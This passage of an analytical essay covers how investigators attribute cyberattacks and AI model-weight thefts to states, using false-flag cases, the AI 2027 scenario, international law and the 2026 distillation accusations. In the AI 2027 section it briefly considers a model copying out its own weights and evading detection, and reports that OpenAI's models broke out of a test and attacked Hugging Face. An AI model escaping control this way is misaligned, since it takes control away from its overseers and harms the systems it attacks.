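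But suppose a security firm had attributed the program to the group only because the same server once controlled it. Anyone who has taken over the server may also have found the program there. Once the analysts know about the server, the match is then likely whoever the thief is. If its probability is 0.9 for state A and 0.7 for everyone else, the result is

(0.300 × 0.9) ÷ (0.300 × 0.9 + 0.035 × 0.7) ≈ 0.92.

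The malware raises the probability that state A is responsible by only two percentage points. Analysts who treat it as independent of the other evidence will put the chance that state A is innocent at about 2 percent, when it should be about 8 percent.

Analysts can also disagree about the starting probabilities. The first team may have given state A 50 percent because of its record, or because of its reputation. If a colleague swaps the starting figures for the two states, state A's probability is only 65 percent after the server overlap. An independent malware match would then raise it to 91 percent, close to the first team's answer, while a match that mostly repeats the server evidence would raise it only to 70 percent. People who start with different suspicions can come to agree, but only if they keep finding new evidence.

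### Olympic Destroyer

These calculations assume that another state would leave traces of state A's hackers only by accident. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, appears to have left traces of another state's hackers on purpose at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games. The Olympic website went down, so people could not print their tickets, and the wifi failed for reporters on site.

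Talos, the security research team of the technology company Cisco, weighed the resemblances that researchers had found to earlier malware:

- Like a program used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, the malware wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. It also looked for a file whose name resembled those used in a bank theft linked to the group.
- It shared 18.5 percent of its code with a password stealer used by APT3, a Chinese group. Both programs used code from Mimikatz, which anyone can download.
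- It created encryption keys with a function that the security firm Intezer had previously seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10.
- It spread through networks and passed on stolen passwords in some of the same ways as NotPetya.

Talos found this evidence contradictory and could not use it to identify the attacker. The Lazarus features, for example, were already public knowledge, so anyone could have copied them.

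Kaspersky had what seemed a much better clue. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus, and SecurityWeek reported that no other file in Kaspersky's database had it. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. They later wrote on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning. Whichever account is right, the motive and some of the methods did not suit Lazarus, so the researchers compared the header with the rest of the program.

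The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of programming tools. But the program contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers also found a second version of the wiping component, with a genuine header. Its timestamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, more than an hour and a half after the attackers had hit hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had probably built this version in a hurry and forgotten to forge its header.

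This discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it. By 25 February unnamed US officials were blaming the GRU and saying that the attackers had also used North Korean internet addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). The security expert Schneier pointed out in *Russians Hacked the Olympics* (2018) that outsiders could not check these claims because the evidence was classified.

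American prosecutors charged six GRU officers in October 2020. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (US Department of Justice, 2020), alleges that the officers deliberately imitated Lazarus and other groups, and that two of them worked on both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. If so, Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue to the attackers' identity, although Talos could not have known that from the malware alone.

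The indictment also says that the officers reused servers and accounts against several victims and often rented servers through resellers. Kaspersky had followed part of such a trail. Securelist describes a control server in Argentina that somebody connecting from Norway had bought from a Bulgarian reseller four months before the attack. A forger would find it much harder to plant four-month-old sales records at a foreign company than to copy a header from a published sample.

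### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, the Russian group mentioned in connection with SolarWinds, used another group's real tools instead of imitations. The NSA and Britain's NCSC disclosed this in a joint advisory (NSA, 2019) after an investigation that took two years, according to Computer Weekly.

The NCSC had already warned that Turla used two spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus. Investigators then found the programs on many more victims' networks, especially in the Middle East, and some of these victims had no sign of Turla's own malware. In some cases a program had been installed from an internet address associated with Iranian hackers, and a Turla server had later connected to the same copy. Turla must have had the encryption keys to do that.

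On one victim's network, investigators also recovered a log of Turla searching more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor, with possible finds marked "MAY BE SHELL". If Turla had installed these backdoors itself, it would have known where they were. The NSA concluded that Turla knew a lot about the Iranian tools but did not know everywhere the Iranians had put them.

Turla had learned much of this by breaking into the Iranians' network. Turla took lists of their victims, passwords, recordings of what the operators typed, and the code to build new versions of Neuron. It also used an Iranian control panel to install its own malware on victims' machines. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) cites the security firm Symantec in identifying the Iranian group as APT34, also called OilRig.

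A victim could therefore have found private malware, valid keys and a connection to an Iranian server, and still have been wrong to blame Iran. This evidence is among the hardest to fake, but Turla did not need to fake it. Turla may not have been trying to get Iran blamed, since the NSA describes the operation as a way for the group to reach more of the targets it wanted to spy on.

According to the advisory, the tools were "very likely" Iranian in origin, and the people behind them were "almost certainly" unaware that Turla was using them. Without the second judgement, readers might have suspected a joint operation by Russia and Iran.

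### Allowing for deception

In the Canadian case, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that state B, if it is the thief, would pose as state A. Suppose also that an attempt to do so would leave both the server and the malware clue 90 percent of the time. The probability of finding both clues if state B is the thief is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.188,

instead of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the probability that state A is the thief falls from 98 percent to about 80 percent.

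More clues that state B could have planted would not help much. A perfect match can even be suspicious, as it was with the Rich header, because an impostor copies what it has seen while the real group changes its tools over time. Investigators should instead look for inconsistencies. A forged feature may contradict the rest of the file, and a group using stolen access may have to search for things the owner would know. Investigators should also look for evidence the suspected impostor could not have reached, such as old sales records or messages between the thieves.

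A state accused of the theft can always claim that someone framed it, and analysts who accept this without evidence could never attribute a theft to anyone. They should ask which other state had the tools, the access and a reason to frame the accused state. They should also estimate the probability that it was framed, and be ready to lower that estimate if a thorough search finds no evidence of framing.

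### "Only a state could have done this"

Officials and security firms sometimes argue that an attack was so advanced that only a state could have carried it out. The argument depends on how rarely anyone else manages such an attack. Suppose the Canadian thief used a method that a state would use in 20 percent of thefts and an insider or criminals in 0.2 percent. The method alone would raise the probability that a state was responsible from the original 70 percent to more than 99 percent.

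If AI agents have made the same method available to more people, the second figure might be 5 percent. The probability that a state was responsible would then still be high, at about 90 percent. But an accusation has to name a particular state, and the probability that state A was responsible would be only about 65 percent. Either state would be equally likely to use the method, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

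### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), skips these steps. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased model, from a fictional American company called OpenBrain. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable", and the president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage China's leading AI company.

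*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's writers, predicts that the US government will find out about the theft within a month. Dean started from a poll of ten people at a January 2025 workshop, who put the chance at 46.9 percent, and raised the figure slightly because the government would be watching AI companies more closely by then.

Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and they thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would take longer. They were also told that a state had stolen the weights, and they estimated only when the government would find out about the theft, not how long it would take to work out which state was responsible. Of the seven older cases, only the Sony attack led to a public accusation within a month of its discovery.

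The scenario better supports the claim that some state was involved. The thieves extract encryption keys through a hardware flaw, copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers and finish within two hours. In a November 2024 workshop poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030. But investigators would still need to consider at least three other explanations, each with some basis in the scenario.

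Russia is also trying to steal the same model. Readers know that it fails, but American officials would have to establish this, and the thieves send the data through several layers of disguised addresses. If officials found traces of both countries' spies in OpenBrain's network, they might blame the wrong country for the transfer.

An insider might also have taken the weights for money or for one of OpenBrain's American competitors. The thieves use an employee's administrator access, and the scenario leaves open whether the employee is willing, coerced or unaware. Dean estimates that about 20 of 2,000 employees with access to important secrets would be leaking them to China in December 2026. Even if that is right, investigators who found one of these employees would still need evidence that the employee helped steal the weights.

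The third possibility is that the model copied its own weights out. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Dean puts the chance of a successful escape by April 2027 at about 1 percent, so China is a much more likely suspect. An escape is still worth checking for, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, though they did not copy their own weights elsewhere.

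Kokotajlo and colleagues were writing a short story about a race between two countries, so they had little reason to describe a long investigation. American spies might also have seen the stolen model arrive in China, which would explain why officials were so sure. The story doesn't mention any such evidence, though, and a president considering retaliation would need it.

### Writing the final judgement

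Britain published a real judgement of this kind on the day the charges against the GRU officers became public. In the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the NCSC assesses "with high confidence" that a particular GRU unit "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the Olympic attack and eight other operations. The statement names the unit Britain blames and gives the probability that it was responsible and the NCSC's confidence in its evidence, but it leaves out what the judgement assumes and what evidence would change it. It also combines the probability and the confidence level in one sentence, which analysts should avoid under the American rules.

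A judgement about a weight theft should answer the questions about the machine, the people, the organisation and the government separately. In the case of the American developer and the Dutch server, investigators were 96 percent sure of the machine, but their other figures each assumed that the previous answer was right. A reader needs probabilities that stand on their own. For the programmer this is 0.96 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, and for the company it is about 73 percent. The chance that the ministry commissioned the theft through this company was about 51 percent. If there is another 6 percent chance that it used somebody else, the total is 57 percent, just enough for "likely". The analysts could then write:

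- The thief almost certainly sent the weights through the rented server in the Netherlands. We have high confidence in this judgement because the developer's traffic records agree with the files on the disk. We assume that nobody altered the disk before the police copied it. Evidence that somebody put the files there later would lower the probability.
- The programmer very likely operated the server during the theft. We have moderate confidence because the messages cover only six of the nine nights. We assume that nobody else was using the programmer's accounts. Proof that the programmer was away from a computer on any of those six nights would lower the probability.
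- The security company likely assigned the work. We have moderate confidence because the internal chat comes from a single allied service. We assume that the chat is genuine and refers to this theft. A private payment to the programmer from another client would lower the probability.
- The intelligence ministry likely commissioned the theft. We have low confidence because this judgement rests on one defector and the ministry's known interest in the model. We assume that the defector was in a position to see the order. An advance payment from the ministry would raise the probability, and an earlier order from the private laboratory would lower it.

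Heuer also recommends reporting how likely the other explanations are. Here the analysts should name the private laboratory as the main alternative to the ministry and give its probability. Otherwise, an official may take "likely" to mean that the question is settled, although there is a 43 percent chance that the ministry did not commission the theft.

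## From the thief to the state behind it

In the invented case, the analysts judged that the intelligence ministry likely commissioned the theft. "Commissioned" could mean anything from the ministry giving the security company a target and a deadline to an official saying over dinner that the model would be nice to have. The ministry's responsibility depends on which of these happened, so after naming the company, investigators still have to find out what ties it had to the government when it took the weights.

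### Five kinds of tie

| Who took the weights | Evidence that would show the tie | Is the theft an act of the state in law? |
|---|---|---|
| Army or intelligence officers | Service records, orders, a government office or payroll | Yes, if they acted in their official role |
| A contractor hired for the job | A contract naming the target, an advance payment, delivery to the agency | Yes, if the state instructed it to carry out this theft |
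| A company acting on a request | A message or meeting before the theft in which an official asks for the model | Yes, if the request amounted to an instruction |
| A company acting for itself with official knowledge | Reports to officials, or proof that an agency watched and did nothing | No, though the state may have breached a duty to stop it |
| Hackers who sell to the state afterwards | Offers to several buyers, a price agreed after the theft | Usually not, unless the state adopts the theft as its own |

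Dates are often the best way to choose between these explanations. If the ministry first mentioned the model a week before the theft, it may have ordered the theft. The company probably acted without an order if it offered the model to three buyers a week afterwards. Payment dates are less reliable because a client may pay only on delivery.

A company may also be a front for intelligence officers. In 2024, US prosecutors charged seven members of the hacking group APT31 (US Department of Justice, *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*). The Treasury described a Wuhan company linked to the group as a front for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). To tell a front from a real contractor, investigators would check whether the company has other customers, private owners and staff who are not on the ministry's payroll.

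### The i-Soon leak

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, on GitHub. The files included contracts, product brochures, staff chats and lists of victims, and two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the leak was real. I-Soon's customers included the Chinese police, the Ministry of State Security and the army.

A year later, American prosecutors charged 12 people, including eight i-Soon employees, two police officers and members of the group APT27. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, they hacked at the direction of the two ministries "and on their own initiative". The i-Soon indictment alleges that the company sold stolen data, or tried to sell it, to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus, and charged $10,000 to $75,000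 for each email inbox. Security Affairs reports that the hackers also sold to third parties. The charges have not been tested at trial.

If the charges are right, i-Soon sometimes stole data on request and sometimes stole it first and looked for a buyer later. Proof that i-Soon carried out an intrusion would therefore not show whether anyone had asked for it. A senior Justice Department official nevertheless described Beijing as orchestrating the whole "hacker for hire" system, according to Razdan, Patrick and Han. A government that regularly buys stolen data certainly encourages theft, but that is a weaker accusation than saying it ordered a particular theft.

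### QTFY

On 26 August 2026, the United States seized three internet domains that QTFY, another contractor group, needed to run two of its products. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and could break into them, and QTRouter hid its users' traffic behind hijacked devices. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, traces the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, founded in 2018.

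The three agencies list business relationships between this company and two MSS units, one of which also gave i-Soon two contracts in 2019. Former soldiers in the group used their contacts to win work. The agencies also conclude that government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used QTRouter, citing Chinese internet addresses and user agent strings, which are short texts that identify the program being used. These strings don't identify the user's employer, so the agencies presumably had other information about the users. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* also mentions payments from the MSS.

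Some of the other ties on the list are much weaker. For example, one of the company's partners was a finalist or winning bidder for at least six radio equipment and software projects at a Chinese military university, which shows only that a partner also did business with the army.

This is good evidence that the Chinese state was a regular customer. But The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reports that QTFY also had customers outside the government, whom the FBI did not name, and its members traded access to victims' networks with freelancers. If QTRouter traffic appeared in an AI developer's logs on the night of a theft, the MSS and the army would be leading suspects, but investigators would still need to find a payment or delivery that matched that theft.

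The Justice Department also had to correct its announcement, which had listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among QTFY's victims. Two days later it changed this to "among the targets" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). The FBI's affidavit had not claimed that the hackers got into all of them. This is a bad mistake to make when asking the public to trust evidence it can't see, although it did not concern the link to the Chinese state.

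China's foreign ministry had already replied that the American statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). This is wrong as a general complaint, because the agencies published about 20 pages of domains, addresses and file hashes. But nobody outside the government can use these to check the payments.

### When private conduct counts as the state's

Under international law, a state is responsible for an act if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The usual guide to which acts count as a state's own is the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

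Article 4 covers the organs of a state, including its army and intelligence services. Their acts count as the state's even if an officer exceeds orders. But an officer who steals a model while off duty to sell it for personal gain is acting as a private person, so the theft doesn't count as the state's act under this article.

Article 8 covers private people who are "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state when they carry out the act. Attribution depends on the state's role in this theft, so a long business relationship is not enough. If the ministry told the security company to copy the developer's emails and the company also took the weights, the question under the Commission's commentary would be whether the extra theft was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it.

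The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming the rebels.

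Critics think this test lets a state escape responsibility by funding a group and leaving the details to it. In 1999 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal declined to follow it in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough, meaning that the state funds or equips the group and helps plan its general activity. Some lawyers want to use this looser test for cyberattacks, because specific orders are hard to find. The ICJ kept its own test in its 2007 ruling on Serbia's responsibility for genocide in Bosnia, and said that overall control stretched state responsibility too far.

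Suppose the ministry paid the security company a monthly fee and supplied some of its malware, but never mentioned the developer. Under the ICJ's test, the theft would not be the ministry's act. Under the Tadić test it might be, if a company with 30 employees can be compared to an armed group and the ministry helped to plan its work. The company's other large customer, the private laboratory, would count against attribution under that test. But if the ministry had asked for this model and the company had agreed to take it, control would hardly matter, because the instruction would be enough to attribute the theft to the state.

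Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The ICJ did not treat the students' initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for the occupation once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to continue it. If a ministry quietly bought stolen weights, the purchase alone would probably not make the state responsible for the theft, because it involves no comparable public approval.

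A court is unlikely to apply any of these tests to a weight theft by China, since neither China nor the United States accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Government lawyers still need the tests, because a state may respond to an unlawful act with measures that would otherwise be illegal, but those measures are themselves unlawful if it has blamed the wrong state.

### A state's duty over its territory

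If investigators can't show that a state was behind the theft, they may be able to show that it allowed the theft. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

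Governments disagree about whether this rule is binding online. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as law, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish it for cyberspace. A 2015 report by a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, lists it only as a voluntary norm.

Even if this rule were binding, a state would break it only if it knew about the activity and had some ability to act. The thief in the invented case used a dentist's router in Penang, but Malaysia would not be at fault for failing to stop traffic it knew nothing about. The government whose ministry watched the security company at work would have a much weaker defense. The accuser would still have to show that copying a private company's files violated the rights of a state.

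### Why spying is hard to call unlawful

Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said QTFY's long campaign suggested "classic espionage", according to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*. Espionage is harder to bring a legal complaint about, because no treaty generally prohibits spying in peacetime. Almost every state sends spies abroad while punishing foreign spies under its own criminal law.

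The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of international law in cyberspace by an independent group of experts, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. Shutting down a hospital to distract the developer, for example, could be a separate violation. The rule against intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, so it fits secret copying poorly. France considers that an intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty even without coercion. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty exists.

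The 2015 US–China agreement not to steal intellectual property for commercial gain is the closest thing to a relevant rule, but it is a political promise, not a treaty. It would apply if the ministry ordered the theft of the weights and gave them to the private laboratory to help it compete, but probably not if the ministry kept the model for surveillance.

International law has no agreed rule that a government must publish its evidence when it accuses another. The UN experts recommended in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated". Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a state has no legal duty to disclose the basis for an attribution, and American officials have taken the same position. If the accused state calls the charge baseless, the accuser does not have to respond with evidence.

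### The distillation accusations

In 2026, Americans accused Chinese companies of distillation. These accusations are the closest precedent in AI, although nobody alleged that the companies took any weights. The accusers described the Chinese government's role differently each time.

On 23 February Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accuses them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed each campaign "with high confidence" and explained why:

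- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. Data attached to their requests led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company.
- The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.
- MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

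Anthropic disclosed much more here than it had about the GTG-1002 hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state in 2025, and the evidence about the companies is convincing. Outsiders could not check the records, but they could judge whether such records would support the conclusion. None of the evidence pointed to a ministry, and Anthropic did not claim that one had ordered the campaigns. It did find that DeepSeek had used its accounts to ask for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. But Chinese companies have to follow the censorship rules wherever they get their training data, so this does not show that the state directed them.

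In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" (quoted in O'Brien (2026), *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). This describes where the distillers are. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* turned it into an accusation against "China-backed actors", which suggests that the government supported them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a bill that a House committee had approved the day before Kratsios' memo would require the executive branch to document any material assistance from foreign governments, so its drafters evidently did not think it was settled whether those governments had helped.

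In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The report names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and adds that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

If the agencies used "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, they put the chance that the government knew at 55 to 80 percent. A government that directs a campaign must know about it, so the chance of direction cannot be higher than that and is probably much lower. Suppose the chance of awareness is 80 percent, and that a government which knows of such a campaign has directed it one time in four. The chance of direction is then

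0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20 percent.

Awareness is also easy to establish. Anthropic published its accusations in February, and the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about distillation in April. In July, US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials had therefore at least heard the accusations by September, so the judgement adds something only if it means that they knew earlier or learned of the distillation from the companies. Even such knowledge would not make the distillation China's own act under Article 8. It is also unclear whether China would have had a duty to stop it, because breaking a company's terms of service does not by itself violate the rights of the United States.

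The agencies' account of the companies contains at least one error. They say DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. Anthropic's records independently support the main charge, but the error is a reason to be careful with the details.

Other evidence links the state somewhat more closely to distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne reports that government documents among them encourage distillation as a general policy but do not instruct companies to distil American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the army uses the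 models, which anyone can download, but not that it helped DeepSeek make them.

The clearest link to the state involves a different group, Chinese military researchers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that these researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A military research institute is an organ of the state, so its official work is attributable to China even without proof that the government ordered it, though attribution alone would not make the work unlawful.

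China rejected the September accusations the next day. The foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said the charges had no legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had argued in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

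The ministry is right that distillation is common and often legitimate. But its reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more serious part of Anthropic's complaint. Defending distillation in general also falls well short of adopting these campaigns as acts of the state. In the Chengdu talks, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

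### The argument from Chinese intelligence law

Some American officials would skip most of this inquiry, arguing that every Chinese company is an arm of the state because the law makes it help the intelligence services. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Mike Pence, then the vice president, cited Chinese law in 2019 when he warned allies against buying equipment from the telecommunications company Huawei.

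Huawei answered with an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not oblige the company to build secret access into its equipment. The 2017 intelligence law also says that the help must be "in accordance with the law" and that agencies must respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found this unpersuasive because what matters is whether a company could refuse the government in practice, not what the statute says. Clarke's point is strong, but it also means that the 2017 law adds little, since companies would face pressure without it.

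But even a company that can't refuse a request has to receive one before it acts on it. Suppose the state asks one company in 50 to help steal a model. If 70 percent of those companies would agree without the law and all of them agree with it, the share of companies that help rises from

0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4 percent to 0.02 × 1.00 = 2 percent.

The law also applies equally to a company that steals for the ministry and one that steals for itself, so investigators can't use it to tell them apart. The test under Article 8 of the UN text is whether the thief was in fact acting for the state, and a general duty to help does not establish that.

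The United States can also compel companies to help its spies. Under Section 702 of its foreign intelligence surveillance law, it can order American communications providers to hand over foreigners' messages, yet few people would call every email company an arm of the NSA. But American companies can fight such orders in court. In 2016, Apple publicly resisted an order to help the FBI unlock a phone, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company resisting the MSS in the same way.

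From what outsiders have seen, China's hacking contractors also look more like sellers in a market than conscripts. I-Soon competed for contracts and offered stolen data to dozens of bureaus, which it would not have needed to do if it simply followed orders. In the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, a California judge similarly found that his hope of selling to the Chinese government did not prove an intent to benefit it.

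The intelligence law is more useful for predicting what happens after a theft. If the private laboratory in the invented case were Chinese and had paid for the weights itself, the ministry could find out and demand a copy.

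## Deciding whether to accuse a state

Once a government believes it knows which state is behind a weight theft, it has to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. It has at least seven options, listed roughly from most secret to most public.

| Response | Proof it needs | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | None | Nothing, though the thief may take it as permission |
| Private protest | Enough to justify a diplomatic quarrel | The accused state learns that somebody has noticed |
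| Company statement | Whatever the company is willing to defend | Which of its records exposed the intruder |
| Joint advisory by several agencies | Technical evidence that all of them accept | Servers, file hashes and methods, which the intruder can then change |
| Sanctions | A legal finding, often to a low standard | A summary of the conduct |
| Indictment | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | A detailed account, and much more if there is a trial |
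| Joint statement with allies | Evidence that satisfies each ally | Secrets shared with the allies, but often little with the public |

### From silence to a joint statement

Governments sometimes stay silent even when they are certain who is responsible. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples from outside computing. After Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear site in Syria, the Syrian government at first kept quiet about the attack and accused nobody. When China stopped exporting rare earths to press Japan to release a fishing captain, Japan did not accuse China directly. Neither victim had a good way to retaliate, and accusing without retaliating would have made them look weak. The United States stayed silent over the OPM breach for other reasons, including the wish to protect sources. A listed AI developer may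 have to disclose a material theft, but it can still decline to name the culprit.

A private protest lets the accused state stop without losing face. If it does not stop, the victim can accuse it publicly. But Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, warn that the accused may see a public accusation as an escalation if it follows private ones. In the invented case, the ministry would learn even from a private protest that somebody had traced the theft, and it might then move the stolen model or look for the defector.

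A company can publish a statement without meeting any legal standard of proof and without naming the country it suspects. In May 2026, the security firm Palo Alto Networks described how intruders had exploited a flaw in its firewalls but accused no one, although the evidence seemed to point to China, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*.

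Agencies often name a state in an advisory to make defenders act faster. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, gave this reason when the agency said Russian military intelligence was exploiting a software flaw. She said network administrators have more flaws than they have time or money to fix, and they move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using one.

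Sanctions can require little proof. To put a company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, the US Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security recommends listing as the first response to distillation, followed by limits on cloud computing and sanctions on individuals. The government would freeze the companies' assets only if they did not change their behaviour, and at each step it would tell them how to get the measures lifted. A government could take the same steps against the security company in the invented case without proving that the ministry hired it. The State Department's October 2026 sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan, the company that Linwei Ding founded, also required no link to the Chinese state.

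An indictment names individuals and usually describes in detail what they did, but prosecutors can seldom arrest suspects in China. If a trial is possible, officials also have to be careful about what they say beforehand because, as Egloff and Smeets point out, a government that declares somebody guilty makes a fair trial harder.

A joint statement with allies takes time to arrange, as a Dutch case from 2018 shows. On 13 April, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The organisation was examining samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer living in England, and the car contained equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch kept the arrests quiet until 4 October and used the time to line up support. The same day, the United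 States charged seven Russian officers, including the four from the car. By the next day, 17 states besides the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had supported the charges in some form, by Egloff and Smeets' count.

### What an accusation is for

Egloff and Smeets argue that a government should first decide what it wants from an accusation, because otherwise it can't judge whether the accusation worked. It may want to establish what states should not do, to deter or stop the intruder, or to make the intruder spend time replacing tools. It may also want to help other victims defend themselves and to strengthen ties with allies. A more self-interested goal is to raise the standing of the agency that solved the case, which may help it protect its budget.

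These goals require different evidence. If the government wants to waste the intruder's time, it should publish details of the servers and malware, and it hardly needs to name a state. To establish a rule, it has to name the state and explain what the state did wrong.

There is some evidence that accusations disrupt hacking operations without deterring anyone. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of how nine hacking groups responded to being exposed. The researchers concluded that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" if they were meant to deter similar behaviour, although the groups did pause their operations. Nine groups are too few to establish a general rule, and the study could not count states that the disclosures had deterred from ever starting.

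In Egloff and Smeets' framework, four factors then make an accusation easier or harder.

The first consideration is intelligence. Officials should ask how certain they are, what sources they might lose by making an accusation, and whether they can keep the case secret until they are ready. Exposing new and expensive tools hurts an intruder much more than exposing tools that anyone can download. If AI agents stole the weights using open-source software, publishing their tools would therefore do the thief almost no harm.

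The second factor is severity, including the kind of act. Egloff and Smeets consider espionage a poor case for showing other states what is forbidden, because most states spy. A government that wants to establish a rule against stealing weights would do better to make an accusation over a theft that benefited a private laboratory than over one that served only an intelligence ministry.

The third factor is the political situation. The United States unsealed its 2014 charges against five Chinese army officers while preparing for a summit with China. The timing made hacking a priority for the two presidents, but it could also have ruined the talks.

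The last factor is what the government can do after the accusation. It should have sanctions or allied statements ready and expect the accused state to respond. Other states may also learn from the publicity. Egloff and Smeets mention an argument that Iran stepped up its online influence operations partly because of the attention given to Russia's.

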